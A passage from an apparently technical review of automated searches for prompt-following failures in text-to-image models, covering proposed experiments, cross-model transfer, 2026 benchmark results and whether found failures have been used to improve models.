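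Counting single words in the training data also misses failures that come from strong associations. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (2026) studies prompts such as "A butterfly is in a bee's hive", as well as a bear doing a handstand and a dragon blowing water. Butterflies and hives may both be common in the training data, but if the model associates butterflies strongly with flowers, it may ignore or distort the hive. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues asked SDXL Turbo for a paper helicopter, it drew a paper aeroplane.

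The prompt about a cat tracking bears could belong with these, because it describes an unusual relation between two familiar animals. To test this, someone would have to count how often the words occur together in all two billion captions, then check whether prompts with the same nouns but different verbs fail more often when the combination is rarer.

### Separating the causes

A better test of the encoder would change it and leave the generator alone. Stable Diffusion 3 allows this without new training, because it has two CLIP encoders and a T5 encoder and can run with T5 switched off. A tester could generate 100 pictures for each of SAGE's prompts with T5 on and another 100 with it off, using the same initial noise. If T5 made a large difference to "a cat drawing a flower" and little to "a cat chasing dogs", that would support what Liu and colleagues say about the two categories. The prompts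 should come from searches on several models, so that no model has an unfair advantage.

The method Du and colleagues used on the mountain and the peafowl would work on SAGE's prompts too. For the cat and bears, a tester could compare three versions:

- the full prompt in the usual way;
- "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of bears", encoded separately and joined;
- the full prompt, with the 71 vectors after "cat" replaced by those from "A photo of a cat and bears".

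If the cat stayed missing in the second version, the generator would be failing to use a clear description of it. If the cat returned only in the third, the cause would lie in how the verb affects the later vectors. For the third version, "cat and bears" and "cat tracking bears" must have the same number of tokens so that the positions match.

A tester could also check whether the encoder's vectors contain the relation at all by training a small classifier to identify who is doing what from the token vectors, then trying it on verbs and animals that weren't in its training data. If the classifier failed with CLIP but worked with T5, CLIP would be a likely source of the problem. If it worked with CLIP, the information must be present, though perhaps in a form the generator hasn't learned to use.

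To check the role of the training data, the tester could keep the encoder frozen and train the generator further on pictures of one animal tracking another, leaving out cats and bears. If the generator then failed less often on the cat tracking bears, that would show that a gap in the original training data contributed to the failures. The encoder could still contribute too, because a generator can learn to make up for poor text vectors. To measure how much the encoder adds to the difficulty, the tester could repeat the training with each encoder and compare how many pictures the generator needs to reach the same failure rate.

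## Do failures found on one model occur in others, including current ones?

Suppose SAGE finds that Stable Diffusion 2.1 leaves the cat out of "A photo of a cat tracking bears". Saying that failures transfer to another model could then mean any of three things, and each needs its own test. The other model may fail on the same prompt. It may draw this cat correctly but leave out the subject of some other unusual action, so the two models share a type of failure but not the failing prompt. Or it may draw both subjects correctly, while a new search still finds failures of other types.

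Testing a particular prompt also requires a control. If the second model fails in 40% of pictures on the prompt about the cat tracking bears, we need to know how often it fails on "a photo of a cat and bears" before we can attribute those failures to the wording that SAGE found.

### ATM's prompts on DALL-E 2 and Midjourney

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du and colleagues gave DALL-E 2 and Midjourney a random selection of the prompts that ATM had found using only Stable Diffusion. The main text shows four pictures from each system, which they present as failures, and the appendix shows more. Midjourney's prompts include "a photo of a tree frog and a cyclist" and the one about a warthog and a traitor. DALL-E 2's include the one about the salmon and the feather.

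Du and colleagues take the eight pictures as proof that the prompts also cause failures in two other systems, but they don't report how often. If these were all the pictures they generated for the test, the true failure rate would be above 69% with 95% confidence, but they don't say that they were. They also don't show what the two systems draw for the original prompts.

Some of the longer prompts have no correct picture. ATM turned a description of clogs into "A type of camouflage with a long, rigid beak", and an artichoke into an "artichoke crab" that people eat by "wiping off the body surface with the teeth". We can't call it a failure when DALL-E 2 produces a strange image for these prompts.

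MULTIMON provides better evidence that prompts transfer. Its pairs of prompts failed 80.0% of the time across four systems, including Midjourney 5.1, and its search used no images from any of them. SAGE's results suggest that failures are often less frequent on another model, as they were on DeepFloyd.

### Searching again on another model

Du and colleagues also describe ATM as transferable because it works with a second sampler, DPM-Solver. ATM succeeded for 76.5% of the long prompts with DPM-Solver and 81.2% with DDIM, both times on Stable Diffusion. But they probably ran a new search for each sampler, because the average similarity between the original and edited prompts is 0.88 for DPM-Solver and 0.84 for DDIM. This measure depends only on the text, so the same prompts would have given the same value. The result therefore shows that the search works with another sampler, but not that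 prompts found with one sampler also fail with the other.

SAGE succeeded in 52.1% of its runs on DeepFloyd, which is stronger evidence that a search can work on a very different model. The evidence for newer models is limited to case studies. Chen and colleagues ran FailureAtlas in full on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo, and also tried it on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a fast version that generates a picture in four steps.

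FLUX.1-dev had trouble with bent keys and keys scattered horizontally. When the prompt specified a square camera, the shape rarely changed. It also often failed to make a camera grey, although other colours worked consistently. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato instead of a pink one, though it could draw a purple one. It also failed on rubber bands and specific numbers of tools such as scissors.

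Chen and colleagues don't report how many combinations they tested to find these examples, so they give no failure rate for either model. Some of the colour failures may also be judging errors. Pink is close to red, and a grey camera can look silver or black, so the vision-language model that judged the pictures may have chosen a neighbouring colour for an acceptable one. The square camera and the bent keys are more convincing because a wrong shape is easier to see.

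A full search on a newer model would take a lot of computation, because FailureAtlas has more to test when the model is better. It needed about 11 million images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 26 million for SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo needs one denoising step per image, while Chen and colleagues ran FLUX.1-dev with 50. At that setting, generating 26 million images with FLUX.1-dev would take 1.3 billion steps.

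### The same types of failure in five models

*FineGRAIN* is the most direct test of whether types of failure recur, because five models were given the same prompts and people judged every picture. Each model made one picture for each of 750 handwritten prompts, and each prompt was assigned to one of 27 failure types. The abstract lists Stable Diffusion 3 Large as the fifth model, but the methods and most of the results list SDXL. The table converts some of the paper's success rates into failure rates.

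| Type of failure | FLUX.1-dev | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour on the wrong object | 6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 60.0% |
| Texture on the wrong object | 56.7% | 36.7% | 46.7% | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| Wrong shape | 40.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Spatial relations | 50.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Human action | 27.6% | 31.0% | 72.4% | 86.2% | 55.2% |
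| Negation | 75.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 82.1% | 53.6% |
| Short text in the picture | 36.0% | 52.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Opposite of the normal relation | 93.3% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Number of objects | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Long text in the picture | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 27 types | 49.0% | 59.9% | 69.4% | 75.7% | 78.9% |

Results on colour prompts improved far more than anything else in the table. SDXL fails on most of them, while the four newer models rarely do. The newer models use T5 alongside CLIP, which may have helped, but they differ from SDXL in many other ways. Results on unusual relations barely improved. One such prompt describes a unicorn riding a man, which resembles the reversed roles that MULTIMON found CLIP confuses.

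Prompt types that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. Across all 27 types, the correlation between the rates for FLUX.1-dev and SDXL is 0.63. Some of this agreement may come from the particular prompts, since every model received the same ones. Testing new prompts of each type would show whether the type itself is difficult.

The rates for single types are rough because each rests on 25 to 30 pictures. A rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so FLUX.1-dev's higher failure rate on negation may be due to chance. A 100% failure rate is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The researchers wrote the prompts to cause failures, so users will see fewer of them.

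In further tests, models failed more often as prompts asked for longer text or more objects. Averaged over the five models, 52.0% of pictures had the right text when it was three tokens long, 13.6% at ten tokens, 0.8% at twenty and none at fifty. In the counting tests, FLUX.1-dev succeeded in 65.5% of pictures with what *FineGRAIN* calls one object, 10.3% with two and 3.4% with three. "Object" here probably means a kind of object, because a sample prompt asks for two red apples and three yellow bananas. If it meant a single item, the result would be hard to reconcile with that of an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which got four objects of one kind right more than a third of the time.

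*FineGRAIN* also compares an automatic judge with the human labels. Llama 3, a language model, writes questions suited to the type of failure, such as how many apples there are. Molmo, a vision-language model, answers them from the picture, and Llama 3 compares the answers with the prompt. On prompts where at least one of the five models succeeded and at least one failed, this judge agreed with the human labels 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore. Some judges did worse when they also saw the original prompt, because they tended to confirm that the picture matched it.

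Molmo's accuracy across all the prompts was 76.5%. About two-thirds of the pictures are failures, so rejecting every picture would have scored about 67% if the test used the five models equally. Molmo is therefore too weak a judge to replace people in measuring failure rates on prompts this difficult.

### What the strongest systems still got wrong in August 2026

Developers had released stronger models by 2026, and *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tests four commercial ones. The researchers started with 7,009 written descriptions of real photographs and had a language model rate how hard each would be to generate. They kept 48 rated 9 out of 10, the highest rating any description received. They didn't select prompts based on one system's failures, so the selection doesn't favour the other three. When researchers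 take prompts that SAGE found on one model and try them on another, the selection favours the second model.

For each picture, GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a list of weighted criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview decided which ones the picture met. The score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0,\; \frac{W_{\text{met}} - W_{\text{errors}}}{W_{\text{possible}}}\right)$$

Here $W_{\text{possible}}$ is the total weight of the prompt's requirements, $W_{\text{met}}$ is the weight of those the picture meets, and $W_{\text{errors}}$ is the penalty for added mistakes. For a prompt about a car-shaped mailbox, FLUX.2 drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels, with a support post passing through a tyre. The picture earned 44 of 54 points and lost 17 for errors, for a score of 50.

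| System | Average score | Garbled text | Faulty geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 84.8 | 16 | 12 |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 19 | 16 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | 27 | 24 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | 29 | 27 |

The last two columns count added errors across the 48 pictures, and one picture can have several. Garbled text and faulty geometry, such as fused parts or extra limbs, were the most common added errors for all four systems. The two leaders' most common failure to follow the prompt was showing the wrong number of objects, with nine miscounts for Gemini 3 Pro Image and eight for FLUX.2. One prompt asked for four boys standing on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8, and only FLUX.2 got the numbers right.

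Missing elements, the failure that SAGE's classifiers detect, were common only for Ideogram 3.0, which had 24 cases. FLUX.2 had four, and missing elements weren't among the most frequent failures for Gemini 3 Pro Image. A search that only checks whether the requested object is present would therefore miss most of the leading systems' failures. Catching the others would require a judge that can read text, count objects and notice a hand with six fingers, all of which are also difficult for vision-language models.

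The large gap between the top two models and the bottom two is probably real, but the order of the top two is uncertain. Their averages differ by 2.5 points, and the mailbox alone, where Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 100, accounts for about one of those points. The judge belongs to the same model family as the winner, which could bias its scores. Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they had no people check the verdicts. They also tested only one picture per prompt, so a low score could reflect an unlucky sample rather than a consistent failure.

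### Current models at the end of 2026

The systems that most people use have changed since the 2023 searches. Tech Times' *OpenAI Previews ChatGPT Images 2 Generation Model with Real-World Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI has replaced DALL-E in ChatGPT with newer image models. The latest, Images 2.6, came out in November, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). In October, 24tv.ua's *Нове покоління Nano Banana усуває найбільшу проблему* ranked the previous version, Images 2.5, first and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 second, but it did not name the leaderboard.

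Google released Nano Banana 2.1 in October, while the more expensive Nano Banana Pro remains its flagship. Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1* reports that Google concedes the new model still misplaces objects. Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* adds that the model renders small print and long paragraphs badly, and that a character's appearance may change between the reference picture and the result. These admissions are good evidence that familiar types of failure persist, but they don't include failure rates.

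No published search for semantic failures seems to cover Images 2.6, Nano Banana 2.1 or MAI-Image-2.6. SAGE's and ATM's success rates were measured on models from 2023 or earlier, so they aren't suitable estimates for these systems. The August benchmark is more recent, but it tests a fixed list of prompts and doesn't use each picture to choose the next prompt.

### Closed systems, rewritten prompts and other kinds of generator

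Testers usually reach these systems through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns a picture, so they can't run any search that needs the model's weights. Some systems may also plan the picture or rewrite the prompt before generating it, and others may not use diffusion at all.

| Search | Closed system | Rewritten prompt | Generator that isn't a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE and ATM prompts | Only prompts found on other models | Gradient must also pass through the rewriter | Needs a new gradient method if the generator picks discrete tokens |
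| Added token embedding | Impossible | Bypasses the rewriter, so it tests only the generator | Possible with the weights |
| Initial noise | Only random sampling | Wording may change between runs | May have no initial noise array |
| MULTIMON | Search on a substitute encoder, then test | May make the two sentences easier to distinguish | Works as before |
| FailureAtlas | Possible, but every picture costs money | Tests the rewriter and generator together | Works as before |
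| Typos and stray characters | Search on a substitute encoder, then test | May correct the damage | Works as before |

The price per picture makes some searches practical and others not. Google charges $0.0336 for a standard Nano Banana 2.1 picture, according to Clubic. At that rate, 100 pictures for one prompt cost $3.36, and FailureAtlas could test all 758 objects without attributes for about $640. A full search as large as the one it needed for SDXL Turbo would cost about $870,000, or half that with Google's batch discount, plus the cost of the judge. Providers may also refuse some prompts, which Abdoli and colleagues had to exclude from their comparison.

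Rewriting prompts could remove some of the failures that SAGE found. A language model might turn "a cat drawing a flower" into "a cat holds a pencil in its paw and draws a flower on paper", which no longer suggests a drawing of a cat. Rewriting could also cause new failures by adding details that the user didn't want. The failure rate still measures what users get, but the tester can't tell whether the rewriter or the generator caused a failure.

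Images 2.6 allows a related test through its complexity setting, which Mediasat says controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it. A tester could run the same prompts at low and high complexity and compare the failure rates. If planning resolved the ambiguity in "a cat drawing a flower" but didn't help with a cat chasing dogs, that would suggest the first failure comes from interpreting the prompt and the second from drawing the scene.

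A noise search needs the initial noise array, and a closed system usually gives the tester at most a seed. With public weights, the search should still be possible on rectified-flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3. These also start from Gaussian noise, but they learn a direction of movement that carries the noise to a picture along a straighter path. *ORCA* gives the training mixture as

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

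where $t$ runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for noise. At $t = 1$ nothing of the picture remains, whereas Stable Diffusion's usual schedule leaves about 7% of its strength. If that remainder causes SAGE's distorted pictures, a noise search should find fewer of them on a flow model. The seed still matters in newer models, since choosing good seeds improved the scores of both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, so other failures that depend on the noise may remain.

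Autoregressive generators are a bigger change. They build a picture from a sequence of discrete visual tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$, much as a language model writes text:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(v_i \mid v_1, \dots, v_{i-1}, p)$$

The program makes a random choice at every token, so there is no single Gaussian array to search. A tester with the weights could instead search the random numbers behind those choices. The Gumbel method, which ATM uses for words, adds a random number to the score of each possible token and picks the token with the highest sum. An image of 4,096 visual tokens with a vocabulary of 16,384 would need about 67 million random numbers, compared with 16,384 for Stable Diffusion. A small change to one of them usually has no effect because the same token still has the highest sum, so the search would need an approximate gradient.

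Abdoli and colleagues classify Hunyuan 3.0 as autoregressive and FLUX.2 as a flow model. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes Google's image models only as "built on Gemini", which doesn't specify how they generate images. A system can combine a language model with a diffusion stage. That stage would have initial noise, but an outside tester couldn't set it.

### Have found failures improved any model?

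No one seems to have published a before-and-after comparison of an image generator trained on prompts from an automatic search for semantic failures. Chen and colleagues suggest using FailureAtlas to decide what training data to add, but don't test this. In the closest result, Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained a text encoder, which improved SDXL's pictures for prompts with typos.

*ORCA*, subtitled "Hunting Compositional Failures in Text-to-Image Diffusion", presents a training method, not a search for failures. It adds a loss term that aligns part of the generator's internal values with features from a separate vision model. Which part is aligned depends on the difference between the prompt's T5 and CLIP vectors. A small model trained this way on COCO reached a GenEval score of 0.291 after 200,000 steps, better than the strongest competing method after 400,000. The method speeds up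 training, but the model's score is still well below Stable Diffusion 2.1's 0.448.

*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) suggests that more training examples may not be enough, because no training set can cover the practically unlimited combinations of objects, attributes and positions. The paper recommends improving the generation process to complement training, since models can often draw the parts of a complex prompt separately. But a training set doesn't need every combination if the model generalises, and a search could help choose the most useful examples.

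Correct pictures for those examples are hard to get from the model itself. Only 4% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of the cat tracking bears include the cat, so a developer would need to generate about 25 to get one that does. An automatic judge would also accept many wrong pictures. If it accepted 90% of correct pictures and 10% of wrong ones, it would accept 3.6 correct and 9.6 wrong pictures out of every 100, so only 27% of the accepted pictures would be correct. The same problem affects *FineGRAIN*'s proposal to keep generating pictures until the judge accepts one.

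A convincing experiment would train models on half of the found prompts and measure their failure rate on the other half, and on ordinary prompts to check for damage. A second group of models should get the same amount of training on randomly chosen prompts. The developer should then repeat the search on every model with the same budget, because a model can learn to draw a cat tracking bears and still have other failures that are just as easy to find.
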